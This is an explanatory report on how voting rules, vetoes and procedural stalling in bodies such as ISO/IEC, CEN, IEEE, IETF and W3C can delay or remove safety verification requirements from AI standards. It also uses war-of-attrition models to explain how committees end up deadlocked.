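# How voting rules and vetoes delay safety verification requirements in AI standards

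## What standards bodies decide and what a verification requirement is

A technical standard is a published set of agreed rules that many organisations can follow when making, testing, describing or managing something. Standards exist for screw threads, steel rails and bank cards, and committees now write them for artificial intelligence too. Most of these committees decide by consensus and by vote. A member who dislikes a clause can object to it, vote against the draft that contains it, or prolong the discussion. This matters most for clauses that would require a developer to prove that an AI system is safe in some stated respect.

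The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines a standard as rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body (Electropedia, *standard*, 2013). The World Trade Organization adds that compliance is voluntary. A binding text is a "technical regulation", and people often confuse the two, according to a handbook on trade rules from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022).

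A standards body is an organisation that writes such documents through a fixed procedure of drafting, comment and decision. The best known are the IEC and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies. The two run a joint AI committee, SC 42, in which each country has one vote. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe through their joint committee, JTC 21. Consortia, which are groups of companies or other organisations, work outside this system and write specifications under their own charters.

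Most of the people who draft standards are engineers, and many work for firms with an interest in the result. Yates and Murphy's *The Role of Firms in Industrial Standards Setting* traces this arrangement to the engineering societies of the late nineteenth century, where it was controversial from the start. Some members feared that company engineers would serve their employers. Others replied that manufacturers would never adopt a voluntary standard they had not helped write. The second view prevailed, and the new standards bodies tried to limit the risk by balancing manufacturers against buyers.

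### How a voluntary text gains force

Governments often turn voluntary texts into law. In 1836 the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia published guidelines on steam boilers after a series of riverboat explosions. Yates and Murphy note that the guidelines were voluntary until 1852, when they became legal regulations.

In the European Union, the European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or a third body, ETSI, to write a standard to support a particular law. If the Commission finds that the finished text reflects the law, it cites the text in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a harmonised standard that carries a "presumption of conformity". According to the Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who must show that a product breaks the law even though it follows the standard. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then demonstrate compliance some other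 way. World trade law also gives standards legal weight, since governments that regulate a product must generally start from the relevant international standard if one exists.

Private parties can also require compliance with a standard, without any legislation. A buyer can cite the standard in a tender or contract, so that a supplier that fails to meet it is in breach. An insurer can make compliance a condition of cover. The catalogue summary of CEN's *FprEN ISO 17007*, a guide to writing documents that will be used to check products, lists regulators, purchasers, procurement teams and insurers among its intended users. Because the list shows only who the publisher hopes will use the guide, it is weak evidence of what insurers of AI firms do today. But requiring compliance in this way is an old and common practice, which helps explain why a company would spend years contesting the wording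 of a voluntary standard.

### From proposal to publication

In *Standards at a glance*, the AI Standards Hub, a British source of guidance for newcomers, identifies six stages common to all standards bodies. The ISO/IEC rulebook, *Directives, Part 1* (2026), sets out the sequence as follows.

1. Proposal: a national body, or another party with the right to do so, proposes a project, and the members of the committee vote on it, normally over 12 weeks.
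2. Preparation: a working group of experts writes a draft and revises it until the group agrees.
3. Committee stage: national bodies comment on successive drafts, for 8 to 16 weeks each time, until the chair judges that there is consensus.
4. Enquiry: the draft goes to all national bodies for comment and a first vote, over 12 weeks.
5. Approval: national bodies hold a formal vote on the finished text, over six weeks. A draft that passes the enquiry without technical changes skips this vote.
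6. Publication: the central office corrects errors and issues the standard within six weeks.

At the default lengths, one pass through the votes and comment periods takes 38 weeks, excluding drafting. Few projects make only one pass. An older ISO table of stage codes has separate entries for proposals returned to their author, committee drafts returned to their working group, and projects the committee deletes.

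These rules are new. ISO (2026) announced in a letter of 1 May that a single rulebook for both organisations would take effect on 5 October 2026, and that projects would have 36 months to reach the approval stage.

### What it takes to verify a safety claim

A verification requirement is a clause that obliges a developer to show, by test, audit, proof or recorded evidence, that a safety claim is true. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside party then checks the product or the organisation against the standard. Verification requirements can differ enormously even for a single claim, such as a developer's statement that its model refuses requests for help in making a biological weapon.

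The least demanding clause would require a documented self-assessment. The developer would write down how it defines such a request, what it did to make the model refuse, which tests it ran and why it considers the results acceptable. It would keep the file and show it to anyone entitled to see it. Because the developer picks both the evidence and the pass mark, even a careless firm could produce a complete file.

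A specified test with a threshold removes those choices. The clause would have to set out the requests or how to generate them, the languages, the number of attempts, whether testers may try to trick the model, who or what decides whether an answer counts as a refusal, and the highest failure rate that passes. Committees can argue at length about the numbers alone. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 requests, a tester needs roughly 3,000 independent requests with no failures to claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit. That calculation holds only for requests like the ones in the sample, and a determined attacker looks for requests unlike them.

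In an outside audit, someone other than the developer does the checking. The auditor might inspect the developer's records, rerun part of the test, or use a secret set of requests that the developer could not train against. ISO defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO itself does not certify anyone. Independent testing suits cases where the risks of non-compliance are high, according to ANSI guidance, and some US regulations require it. However, an audit is only as demanding as the requirements it checks. An auditor who checks a self-assessment can confirm that the file exists and is in order, but may learn little about the model.

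Under ISO and IEC drafting rules, a standard must be usable by a manufacturer, a buyer or an independent body, and may not prefer one kind of assessor over another. The new edition of ISO/IEC 17007 keeps this neutrality as one of its principles, along with the comparability of results (ISO/IEC, 2026). A committee can therefore decide what a developer must show, but a requirement that a third party do the checking usually has to come from a law, a contract or a certification scheme.

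Technical tools are the remaining option. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. It could cover a narrow part of the claim, such as that every request passes through a filter before the model can answer. Proving the whole claim would require a mathematical definition of a dangerous request, which ordinary language does not supply. Signed records use cryptography to tie a test log to one version of a model, so that a later reader can detect tampering or a swapped model. They protect well against falsified tests, but they do not reveal whether a test was adequate.

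### Management process and measured behaviour

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard that a newcomer is most likely to meet, contains very little of this. SC 42 produced the standard, whose full title is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023). National bodies received the final draft on 6 October 2023, voting closed on 1 December, and the standard was published later that month. ISO describes it as the first international standard with requirements for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. It applies to organisations of any size or sector that develop, provide or use AI. Organisations can seek certification against it, and Davies's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template* takes privacy professionals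 through the clauses they would have to implement.

A certificate of this kind is evidence about the organisation. It can show that the firm in the example has someone responsible for misuse, has a procedure for assessing risks, and regularly reviews both. It does not show how often the model refuses, and two certified firms may sell models that behave very differently. A standard for measured behaviour would apply to the model itself and state what to measure, how to measure it, and what result is good enough.

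Process standards are useful because they fit firms of every kind and do not become outdated with each new model, and because a firm with no testing routine is unlikely to test well. But they cannot replace measurement, and sometimes they do not even satisfy a regulator's demand for process. The European Commission considers that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the EU's AI Act requires, and it has requested a separate standard for that purpose. The same request covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which a committee can hardly address without considering measurement. Europe has still adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026) is the Slovenian edition, published in May. Adoption alone creates no presumption of conformity, which depends on citation in the Official Journal.

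### Why verification divides a committee

Agreeing on a definition of "training data" costs a committee's members almost nothing, but if a clause requires a test, somebody has to pay for it, and pay again when the model changes. The test may also find faults, and if results are comparable, which is an aim of the principles in ISO/IEC 17007, customers can compare one supplier's faults with another's. The records stay on file, and a regulator or an opposing lawyer may ask for them. A firm can sincerely favour safety and still not want to create such records using a test method it distrusts.

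A member may have good reason to distrust a test, because measurement of AI behaviour is immature. Two laboratories can report different failure rates for the same model if they use different requests and different criteria for what counts as a refusal. Older industries deal with this through interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories run the same method on the same object and compare results. Until laboratories have done this for an AI test, the objection that it is not ready may be correct. But the same objection is also convenient for a member that never wants the test, and other members cannot easily tell whether the concern is sincere.

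Some historical evidence supports the contrast with vocabulary. Yates and Murphy describe how the American Institute of Electrical Engineers standardised electrical units with wide internal support, while some members resisted standards for industrial goods. An attempt at a standard wire gauge failed in the early 1890s because members could not agree on what role, if any, the institute should have in standardising products. Around 1900 a quarrel broke out over standards for testing iron and steel rails. Critics accused one American committee of serving the steel makers and called its specifications too lenient. Its chairman, William Webster, answered that the engineers from outside the steel industry had been too busy to attend. These two episodes are over a century old, so they illustrate the pattern more than they establish it for AI. Vocabulary can also have consequences, since a definition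 can determine which systems a rule covers.

### Formal veto and the power to stall

A formal veto lets one participant stop a text by refusing consent. No single country has one when ISO and IEC committees draft a standard. Consensus in these committees means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from "any important part of the concerned interests", and it need not be unanimous. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but ISO/IEC state that sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto", and the leaders may record the objection and carry on. A large enough minority of countries can defeat a draft in the later votes, but those countries must act together and openly.

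The power to stall is easier to get. Committees must respond to every comment they receive, so a member can create work by sending many. After an eight-week comment period, the secretariat has up to four weeks to compile the replies and propose a next step. If it proposes to move ahead, two members can force a meeting by objecting within eight weeks. If the meeting doesn't settle the matter, a new draft follows within 12 weeks and the comment period starts again. One round can therefore take 32 weeks, plus the wait for the meeting, even if everyone follows the rules and acts in good faith. The chair can cut this short by declaring consensus despite the objection, but a cautious chair may allow several rounds.

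Delay of this kind can have the effect of a veto, because opponents who keep a draft in committee for long enough can end the project without winning a vote. The central office automatically cancels a project that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before its 36-month limit, though the committee may ask for one extension of up to a year. The committee can still publish some of the work as a Technical Specification, a document of lower standing that ISO and IEC use for subjects still under development. Time spent on interlaboratory testing does not count towards the limit. This allows more time to develop a clause based on a new test method, but it also gives opponents a respectable reason to ask for another trial.

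## Voting rules and the points at which an AI standard can be blocked

The number of votes needed to keep a verification requirement out of an AI standard varies widely between standards bodies. At ISO and IEC, just over a quarter of the votes is enough to defeat a draft. At CEN, the votes of three large countries can be enough. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the technical rules of the internet, does not count votes when its working groups decide. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes technical standards for the web, seeks consensus and refers unresolved objections to a council. The rules for approving a finished text are as follows.

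| Body | Who decides | What approval takes | Abstentions | What an objection triggers | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC, including JTC 1 and SC 42 | National bodies, one vote per country | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Do not count | The committee must respond to every comment; a negative vote needs technical reasons | Parent committee, then technical management board, then council board |
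| CEN | National bodies | 55% of votes in favour, from countries with 65% of the voting countries' population | Do not count | The committee must decide how to follow up each enquiry comment | A pending appeal holds up ratification |
| CENELEC | National bodies | A simple majority of votes, and 71% of weighted votes | Do not count | As in CEN | As in CEN |
| IEEE | People or companies in a ballot group | 75% of the group returns a ballot, and 75% of yes-or-no votes are in favour | Count towards turnout; 30% or more sinks the ballot | Unresolved negative comments go back to the whole group | Standards committee, then the IEEE standards board |
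| ANSI-accredited committees | A voting group balanced by interest | Each developer sets its own figure; two-thirds of votes is typical | Usually count towards turnout only | The developer must try to resolve it and explain the right of appeal | The developer, then ANSI |
| IETF | Individuals, with no membership | Rough consensus, then approval by a steering group | No vote to abstain from in working groups | The working group must address its substance | Area director, steering group, Internet Architecture Board |
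| W3C | Working group participants, then member organisations | Consensus, with no fixed percentage | Do not block | A formal objection that nobody can settle goes to a council | A vote of members, if 5% of them ask for one |

### Eight votes out of thirty

Each country's national body chooses whether to be a participating member, an observer, or neither on each ISO or IEC committee. Participating members must vote, but abstaining satisfies this duty. A participating member that misses a ballot gets a reminder and becomes an observer if it gives no satisfactory answer within four weeks.

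SC 42 now follows the same rules as every other committee. Its parent committee for information technology, JTC 1, used to have its own supplement, but ISO replaced that supplement with the new single rulebook. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) gave an update on the change in its second-quarter newsletter.

ISO and IEC apply the same two tests at the enquiry and formal vote stages. Two-thirds of the votes from participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be negative. Any national body may vote at these stages, so the second test also counts votes from countries that take no part in the committee.

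Suppose 30 participating members vote and nobody else does. If 22 approve and 8 reject, 73% are in favour and the draft meets the two-thirds test. But 8 out of 30 is 26.7%, which is over the one-quarter limit on votes against, so the draft fails. With 7 votes against, it would have passed. When only participating members vote, a draft therefore needs 75% approval, and the two-thirds test makes no difference.

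Votes from outside the committee can change this result. If 10 more countries vote and all of them approve, the 8 negatives are only 20% of 40 votes and the draft passes. The opponents would then need 11 participating members to stop it. If 4 of the 10 vote against instead, 7 participating members are enough, because 11 negatives out of 40 is 27.5%. Both sides therefore have a reason to seek votes from countries that have never sent anyone to a meeting.

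Abstentions lower the number of negative votes needed to block a draft. If 6 of the 30 participating members abstain and no outsiders vote, 7 negative votes defeat the draft. If 12 abstain, 5 are enough. ISO and IEC sensibly encourage a national body to abstain when it lacks expertise or agreement at home. Many countries may lack the expertise to judge a clause about testing AI models, and their abstentions would make it easier for a small group of confident opponents to block the draft.

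ISO and IEC also discard negative votes that come without technical comments. In the example, if one of the 8 opponents gives no technical reason, 7 negatives remain out of 29 votes, or 24.1%, and the draft passes. If it is unclear whether the comments are technical, the committee manager contacts the national body within two weeks, and the technical management board takes over if they cannot agree. A country cannot vote yes on condition that the committee changes the text, so a country that objects only to the test clause must either accept the clause or reject the whole standard.

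When several committees write a standard together, only the lead committee's participating members count towards the two-thirds test, according to a summary of a 2026 ISO resolution by JSA, the Japanese standards association. Before the enquiry, however, the draft needs consensus in every committee involved. A verification standard shared between AI and cybersecurity committees could therefore stall in either one.

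A national body that loses has eight weeks to appeal. From SC 42, an appeal goes to JTC 1, then to the technical management board, and finally to the council board. Appeals about drafts must raise a question of principle or concern content that could harm the reputation of ISO or IEC. A member may argue that a decision is bad for safety or for international trade, so either side of a dispute over verification could find grounds to appeal. But appeals are a weak way to stop a text, because work continues while the appeal is pending, up to and including the final vote.

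### Countries and populations in Europe

CEN weights countries by population, which gives large countries far more power to block a standard than they have at ISO. Under CEN-CENELEC's internal regulations (2026), a European standard passes in CEN if at least 55% of the votes are in favour and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted. CENELEC, the electrotechnical body, requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of a count in which each country has a set weight.

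Under CEN's rule, Germany, France and the Netherlands could together block a draft in a vote among the 27 EU countries, even if the other 24 voted for it. The three have about 170 million of the EU's roughly 450 million people, or 38%. The draft would get 89% of the votes but fail, because the 24 countries supporting it have only 62% of the population.

Small countries can also block a standard, but it takes many more of them. If the 13 smallest EU countries vote no, the remaining 14 have 52% of the votes, short of the required 55%. Those 13 countries have about a tenth of the EU's population. Organising 13 national bodies is much harder than organising three, so a standard is probably more likely to fail the population test.

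CEN and CENELEC count votes in two ways on standards requested by the European Commission, including those for the AI Act. One count covers all members of CEN or CENELEC, and the other covers only the "Blue-type" members, broadly the national bodies of the EU and of countries closely tied to its single market. A draft passes if the Blue-type members approve it, however the other members vote, and fails if both counts are negative. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, the organisations adapted their rules to comply with a 2022 amendment to EU law.

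Sometimes the full membership approves a draft and the Blue-type members reject it. This would happen in the example if all the non-EU members, among them the United Kingdom and Turkey, joined the 24 supporters. The three opponents would then have only about 27% of the population in the full count, but they would still defeat the draft in the EU count. The result is then "pending". The technical committee discusses it within two weeks and sends advice to the Technical Board, the body that oversees technical work. If the board finds no consensus, its Blue-type members decide by a weighted vote of their own. The three countries would block the draft in that vote too, unless one of them changed its mind.

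### Turnout in American committees

In the United States, ANSI accredits the organisations that develop national standards. *Governing the Anti-commons* (Simcoe, 2013) lists ANSI's conditions for accreditation: open participation, a balance of interests, due process, a formal appeals process and consensus. ANSI defines consensus much as ISO and IEC do, but leaves the exact threshold to each developer. In the example in ANSI's requirements, a majority of the voting group must cast a ballot and two-thirds of the yes-or-no votes must be in favour.

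IEEE, an engineers' association accredited by ANSI, has long used stricter figures. Its voters are individuals in some projects and companies in others. In a ballot group of 80, at least 60 must return a ballot. If exactly 60 do and 17 of them abstain, 43 votes remain, and 11 negatives defeat the draft. If 18 abstain, the ballot fails even without any negative votes, because abstentions have reached 30%. It also fails if 21 voters don't reply. Missing replies can therefore block a draft at IEEE, whereas ISO and CEN ignore them when counting votes.

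A negative vote at IEEE also starts another round of work, because the committee must try to resolve the comments that came with it. The committee sends any comments it cannot resolve, along with its replies, to the whole ballot group, whose members may then change their votes. This gives a lone objector with a good argument a chance to persuade the others, but the objector cannot stop a draft that still has 75% support.

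### Rough consensus and formal objections

The IETF has no formal members, and people take part as individuals. *Standards Governance Structures*, a chapter of a guide to standards practice, treats it as the extreme case of openness. Without members, it would be hard to decide who could vote, and a company could swing a result by sending fifty employees to a meeting. Working groups decide by "rough consensus" instead of voting. RFC 2418 (1998), the IETF's guidelines for working groups, defines the required support only loosely, with 51% of the group not enough and 99% more than enough.

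Pete Resnick's *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014), an informal guide to rough consensus, gives more weight to reasons than to numbers. The chair of a working group may ask people to hum for or against a proposal to gauge opinion. The chair then asks the objectors what is wrong with it, and the group discusses their answer. The group might fix the problem, show that it does not exist, or decide that it is an acceptable tradeoff. Once the group has properly considered the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the objector still disagrees.

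An engineer might object that a proposal for signed records tying a safety test to one version of an AI model would reveal trade secrets. If the group changes the records to store only a fingerprint of the model, and the engineer cannot identify anything else that would leak, the chair may overrule a continued objection. If the engineer points to a leak that nobody has answered, the chair should not declare consensus, however many people want to move on. Resnick argues that a group may lack rough consensus with a hundred supporters and five opponents, and may have it with five supporters and a hundred opponents if no technical argument from the hundred remains unanswered.

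This is nearly the reverse of ISO's rule, under which 8 countries out of 30 can defeat a final draft as long as their reasons are technical, even if the committee has answered every one of them. The IETF approach makes it harder to block a text without an argument, but it depends heavily on the chair's judgement. A participant who thinks the chair got it wrong can appeal to the area director, then to the steering group, and then to the Internet Architecture Board. The steering group must also approve the finished text. Any one of its members can put a document on hold by raising an issue for discussion, and although colleagues can override the hold, they usually try to resolve the issue first.

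W3C also seeks consensus but gives dissenters a more formal remedy. Anyone in a working group can register a formal objection, and so can a member organisation when it reviews the finished text. If staff cannot resolve the objection, a council drawn mainly from W3C's elected advisory and technical boards upholds or overrules it, by majority vote if necessary. Under the process adopted in 2023, members can challenge the outcome if 5% of them ask for a vote. A single objector can therefore force a review but not decide its result. Other consortia set their own thresholds by charter.

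### Veto points from proposal to citation

A verification requirement can fail well before the final vote, which is the most visible place to block a standard. A harmonised standard has six main veto points.

At ISO and IEC, a committee must first accept the project by a two-thirds majority of the participating members that vote. At least four of the members voting in favour must also promise experts, or five if the committee has 17 or more members. A proposal could therefore win 25 votes to none and still fail because only three countries offered experts. The proposer can then ask for one more four-week ballot to find others. A country that votes against a proposal must give a reason, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge whether the reason is good.

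In Europe, the Technical Boards use the weighted thresholds and the double count to vote on whether to accept the Commission's request, and again when they adopt a new project to meet it. At least five members must commit to take part. Refusing a Commission request would be drastic, but there are less conspicuous ways to block a requirement, for example by limiting a project's scope. If the agreed scope of an ISO project covers only management processes, adding product testing later requires consensus to expand the scope and a two-thirds vote of the committee. Opponents of testing may find it easier to limit the scope than to vote down a finished safety standard.

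The working group is the next veto point, and probably the most important one for a single clause. National bodies approve or reject whole drafts, so they never vote separately on a clause that the experts left out. Experts at ISO and IEC sit in a personal capacity and decide by consensus, so no set share of votes can block a clause. If they cannot agree on a failure rate, the convenor may find it easiest to drop the number and keep a general duty to test. Outsiders will struggle to find out who insisted on dropping the number, because participants are not allowed to comment publicly on others' positions in meetings.

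The draft then goes to the wider committee. If the chair of an ISO or IEC committee is unsure whether there is consensus, a two-thirds vote may settle the question. In CEN and CENELEC, a majority is enough. An opponent with a quarter of the votes therefore cannot keep a draft in committee under either system, although at ISO the same quarter could defeat it at the enquiry.

A failed enquiry has different consequences in the two systems. At ISO and IEC, the chair can send a revised draft to another vote, return it to the committee for comments, turn it into a Technical Specification, or ask the committee to cancel the project. In Europe, the committee reviews the comments and can still prepare a text for the formal vote. It may also hold a second enquiry. If that also shows no consensus, the rules do not allow a third, and the committee must consider another type of document or abandon the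 work.

At the formal vote, members can no longer negotiate technical content. European members have eight weeks to accept or reject the text as it stands, and CEN-CENELEC allow limited technical corrections afterwards only in exceptional cases. If members reject the text, the Technical Board decides what to do next. A committee can ask for a second formal vote on a harmonised standard, a request that requires a simple majority under CEN-CENELEC guidance from 2026. ISO and IEC send a rejected text back to the committee, which may revise it, publish it as a Technical Specification or cancel it. European, ISO and IEC committees can skip the formal vote when the enquiry is positive and leads to no technical changes. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes a 2025 exception for AI standards.

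Blocking a European standard also restricts what individual countries can do. Once CEN or CENELEC adopts a project, a "standstill" normally begins, and national bodies may not publish standards that would prejudice the result. A country that wants a stricter national test in the meantime must ask the Technical Board for permission, and the board has up to five months to answer. A faster route exists for urgent safety problems, but it amends a European standard, so it is of little use before one exists. The standstill usually protects the single market from 27 competing rules, but in a deadlock it also lets opponents of a European requirement hold back national ones, unless the board lifts the restriction.

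The Commission holds the last veto because it decides whether to cite a finished standard in the Official Journal, and national bodies cannot outvote it. Under the regulation that governs the system (European Union, 2012), the legal requirements behind a harmonised standard should be precise so that standards bodies do not misinterpret them. But the AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy in high-risk systems, which leaves room for the committee and the Commission to disagree. A member state or the European Parliament can also formally object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then refuse, restrict or withdraw the citation.

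The Commission can support verification by declining to cite a standard if the committee dropped a test to win votes. But refusal does not restore the test, and it leaves companies without a harmonised standard until the committee, whose members have already disagreed about the test, produces another draft.

### How the stages add up

Delays add up when a standard has to pass several veto points in a row. For example, a standard with five six-month stages takes 30 months if it passes each stage at the first attempt. If each attempt instead has a 0.7 probability of success, and the committee repeats a failed stage until it passes, each stage takes an average of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, attempts. That is about 8.6 months per stage, or about 43 months for all five.

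The 0.7 chance of success at each stage is an illustration, not a measured rate, but it shows how ordinary setbacks add up. Only 17% of projects would get through all five stages without a repeat (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), and about one in ten would take five years or longer. Opponents could add another 8.6 months on average by halving the chance of success at just one stage, to 0.35.

Real committees can be faster or slower than this model. A second attempt may be more likely to succeed, because the drafters have seen the objections and had time to respond. But a failed vote can force a draft to repeat more than one stage. If a draft that failed the formal vote had to return to the working group and pass the enquiry again, the average time would rise from 43 months to about 50.

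## How the power to block turns into delay

The 43-month estimate for five stages attributed every failed attempt to chance, but committee members also hold out on purpose because each side expects the other to give up first. Economists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides suffer losses for as long as they stay in and the first to quit loses. According to Levin's lecture notes *Wars of Attrition* (2004), the earliest models came from evolutionary biology, where researchers used them to study conflict.

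A standards committee can turn into a war of attrition when members want different outcomes, can each hold up agreement, and have no compromise available. In principle, the side that gains more from its preferred text could pay the other to give in. But as Farrell and Simcoe (2009) explain in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because rivals who pay each other to agree may face trouble under competition law. A promise to return the favour on a later standard is hard to enforce. One IEEE committee on short-range wireless links disbanded after three years because rival camps, each with its own consortium, could not agree on a protocol.

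Farrell and Saloner (1988), in *Coordination through Committees and Markets*, were the first to model standards committees this way. They compared a committee, which negotiates before anyone makes an irrevocable choice, with a market, in which a firm commits to a design and hopes that others follow. The committee is slower but reaches a common standard more often, and it does better overall even after allowing for the value of speed. They also found that a mixture, in which firms negotiate but can also go ahead without the others, works better than a committee alone. If a member of the mixed system holds out too long, other firms may settle the standard in the market without it.

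### The cost of waiting

In the simplest version of the model, two evenly matched groups of firms disagree about one clause, and the standard cannot go ahead until one group gives in. Each group values getting its way, rather than giving in, at v. Each month of deadlock costs each group c, which includes staff time, travel and sales lost because there is no standard.

Holding out for another month costs a group c and gains it v if the other group gives in. If the chance of that is p, the expected gain is p × v. The group would never quit if this gain were larger than c, and would quit at once if it were smaller, so a drawn-out contest requires p = c/v. The same reasoning applies to the other group, so each side concedes at a rate of c/v a month. The deadlock ends when either side concedes, which happens at a combined rate of 2c/v a month, so its expected length is v/(2c) months.

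If v is 12 million and c is 1 million, each side concedes at a rate of one-twelfth a month and the expected delay is six months. Over those six months the two groups spend 12 million between them, which is as much as winning is worth. On average, neither does better than if it had given in on the first day. The delay varies a lot, and about one such deadlock in seven lasts more than a year. A committee that has already been stuck for a year should still expect another six months, because in the model neither side becomes more likely to concede as time passes.

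The ratio of the value of winning (v) to the cost of waiting (c) determines the expected delay. If v doubles, the expected delay doubles to 12 months. If c also doubles, the delay returns to six months. A reform that only makes meetings cheaper could therefore prolong a dispute by lowering c.

These results assume that each side knows what the other stands to gain and lose, that their costs stay constant, and that they cannot compromise. The formula describes only one of the possible outcomes. In another, one side never concedes and the other, expecting this, gives in immediately, so there is no delay. Farrell and Simcoe think this outcome is more likely when everyone sees one firm as the natural leader, as IBM may once have been in computing.

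When the sides are unequal, the two-sided formula gives a result that Levin considers strange. If winning is worth 24 million to one group and 12 million to the other, the group with more at stake gives in twice as fast and loses two times out of three. This is because each side's rate of conceding has to keep the other indifferent between conceding and holding out. Levin suggests that the group with less at stake might realistically drop out at once. The formula is therefore most useful for disputes between roughly equal sides.

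### The effect of one more veto

Many clauses have more than one opponent. Suppose four members object to a clause, and each holds out for 12 months on average. With all four still objecting, the average wait for the first to drop its objection is 12/4, or 3 months. The second takes another 12/3, or 4 months, the third another 6, and the last another 12. The committee therefore waits an average of 25 months if all four must agree, and 13 if three are enough.

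Waiting for the last objector accounts for almost half the delay. Within the first year, the committee has a 53% chance of clearing at least three of the four objections and a 16% chance of clearing all four. A fifth objector would add only 2.4 months under unanimity, so the requirement to satisfy everyone matters more here than the exact number of objectors.

This calculation assumes that objectors act independently and that each is equally likely to drop out in any month. If the four are allies and drop their objections together, the average wait is 12 months under either rule. Objectors may also behave differently if each hopes that another will take the blame for blocking the text. The rule itself can change how long they hold out. An objector who knows that three agreements are enough can no longer demand much for being the fourth to agree, and may settle sooner.

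The formal bodies do not require unanimity, but a chair who keeps revising a draft until nobody objects creates much the same delay.

### Whether delay selects the better proposal

In the simple model, delay is pure waste because both sides already know everything relevant, so two evenly matched sides would do better to toss a coin on the first day. But a coin toss is as likely to pick a bad proposal as a good one, and a contest of patience might choose better. Farrell (1996), in *Choosing the Rules for Formal Standardization*, examined this possibility and found that the contest can still be too slow. Farrell and Simcoe developed the argument in a paper whose final version appeared in 2012.

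In Farrell and Simcoe's model, two firms each propose a design, and each privately knows how good its own is. Both benefit from a better standard, but the firm whose design wins gets a larger share of the benefit. Farrell and Simcoe call this advantage "vested interest". A firm with a good design has more to gain from winning, so it holds out longer. The firm with the worse design concedes first, and the better design wins.

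The committee takes time to reach this result, and the delay grows with vested interest. If the winner and loser benefited equally, the firm with the worse design would concede at once. If the winner gets far more, even a firm with a mediocre design has reason to wait. Delays are longest when both designs are good, which is also when choosing the worse one would do the least harm.

Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral member who knows nothing about the quality of either design. This member lets the contest run for a while and, if neither firm has conceded, picks a winner at random. In the worked example below, which uses their formulas, quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The results show the average quality of the chosen design, marked down for delay.

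| How the committee decides | Winner gets twice the loser's share | Winner gets three times the loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| Waits until one firm concedes | 53 | 46 |
| Tosses a coin at once | 50 | 50 |
| Waits, then a neutral member tosses a coin | 57 | 55 |
| Picks the better design at once, if it could identify it | 67 | 67 |

Waiting is slightly better than an immediate coin toss when the winner gets twice as much as the loser, but worse when the winner gets three times as much. In both cases, using the neutral member is better than either method. If a year's delay reduces the standard's value by about 10%, the neutral member should step in after about 14 months in the first case and 10 months in the second. Without this member, the average deadlock would last about 27 months in the first case and 55 months in the second.

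A neutral member can help even without knowing which design is better, because the worst designs drop out early. A firm that knows its design is poor would rather concede to a rival whose design is probably much better than win a coin toss and have to use a poor standard. By the time the neutral member steps in, both remaining designs are fairly good, so choosing between them at random does little harm.

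In practice, the neutral member could be a government agency that will decide by a set date unless the industry agrees first. It could also be a group of members with no stake in either design who hold the deciding votes, or a customer large enough to settle the matter through its purchases. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, note that some standards bodies let one party break deadlocks. An openly random choice would be harder to defend, because firms might refuse to adopt the result. A permanent rule of random choice could also attract poor proposals from firms hoping to get lucky.

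If the same model is right, some popular remedies will not work. More frequent meetings help if members have technical work to finish, but do little if members are waiting for each other to give in. Making everyone more impatient does not help either, because members settle sooner but lose more from each month of delay, so the total loss stays the same. Measures that narrow the gap between winning and losing are more promising. For example, a standards body can require the winner to license its patents on reasonable terms, or it can start work before firms have built products around rival designs.

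### When delay suits the opponent

None of these papers applies the model to safety verification, so the conclusions here are inferences from the theory rather than findings about real committees. Safety verification differs from the model mainly in its default, the rule that applies until the committee decides. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, nobody earns anything until the committee agrees, and both firms would rather accept the rival design than have no standard. These assumptions are reasonable for a plug or a file format, because firms need a common design before their products can work together. But developers usually do not have to run a safety test while a committee is still arguing about it, so a developer that opposes the test already has the outcome it wants.

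Suppose a proposed clause would cost a developer 1.5 million a month in testing and delayed product releases, while sending people to the committee costs it 0.2 million a month. Each month of deadlock leaves the developer 1.3 million better off than conceding would. In the earlier example, each side sometimes gave in because waiting was expensive. This developer gains by waiting, so it has no reason to concede even if it expects never to win the argument.

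Levin's notes include a player of this kind, who gains from waiting and therefore never quits. If the test's supporters know they face such an opponent, and they lose anything by waiting, they do best to give in immediately. The committee may then publish the standard on time but without the test. The power to block can therefore remove a requirement without causing any visible delay, and a study that measures only how long standards take would not detect this effect.

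Long deadlocks are more likely when neither side can tell how stubborn the other is. Suppose each side has a 50% chance of being the kind that never concedes and, as in the first example, has 12 million at stake and costs of 1 million a month. In Levin's solution, a side that will ever concede does so within about eight months. There is a 25% chance that both sides are stubborn, in which case the deadlock never ends on its own. If each side has only a 10% chance of being stubborn, the eight months become about 28, and the chance of a permanent deadlock falls to 1%.

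In this version, the longer a deadlock has lasted, the more likely it is that both sides are stubborn. After the cut-off, there is no reason to expect another round of talks to succeed. Supporters of a test could be stubborn in this sense if their own government or members would not forgive them for dropping it.

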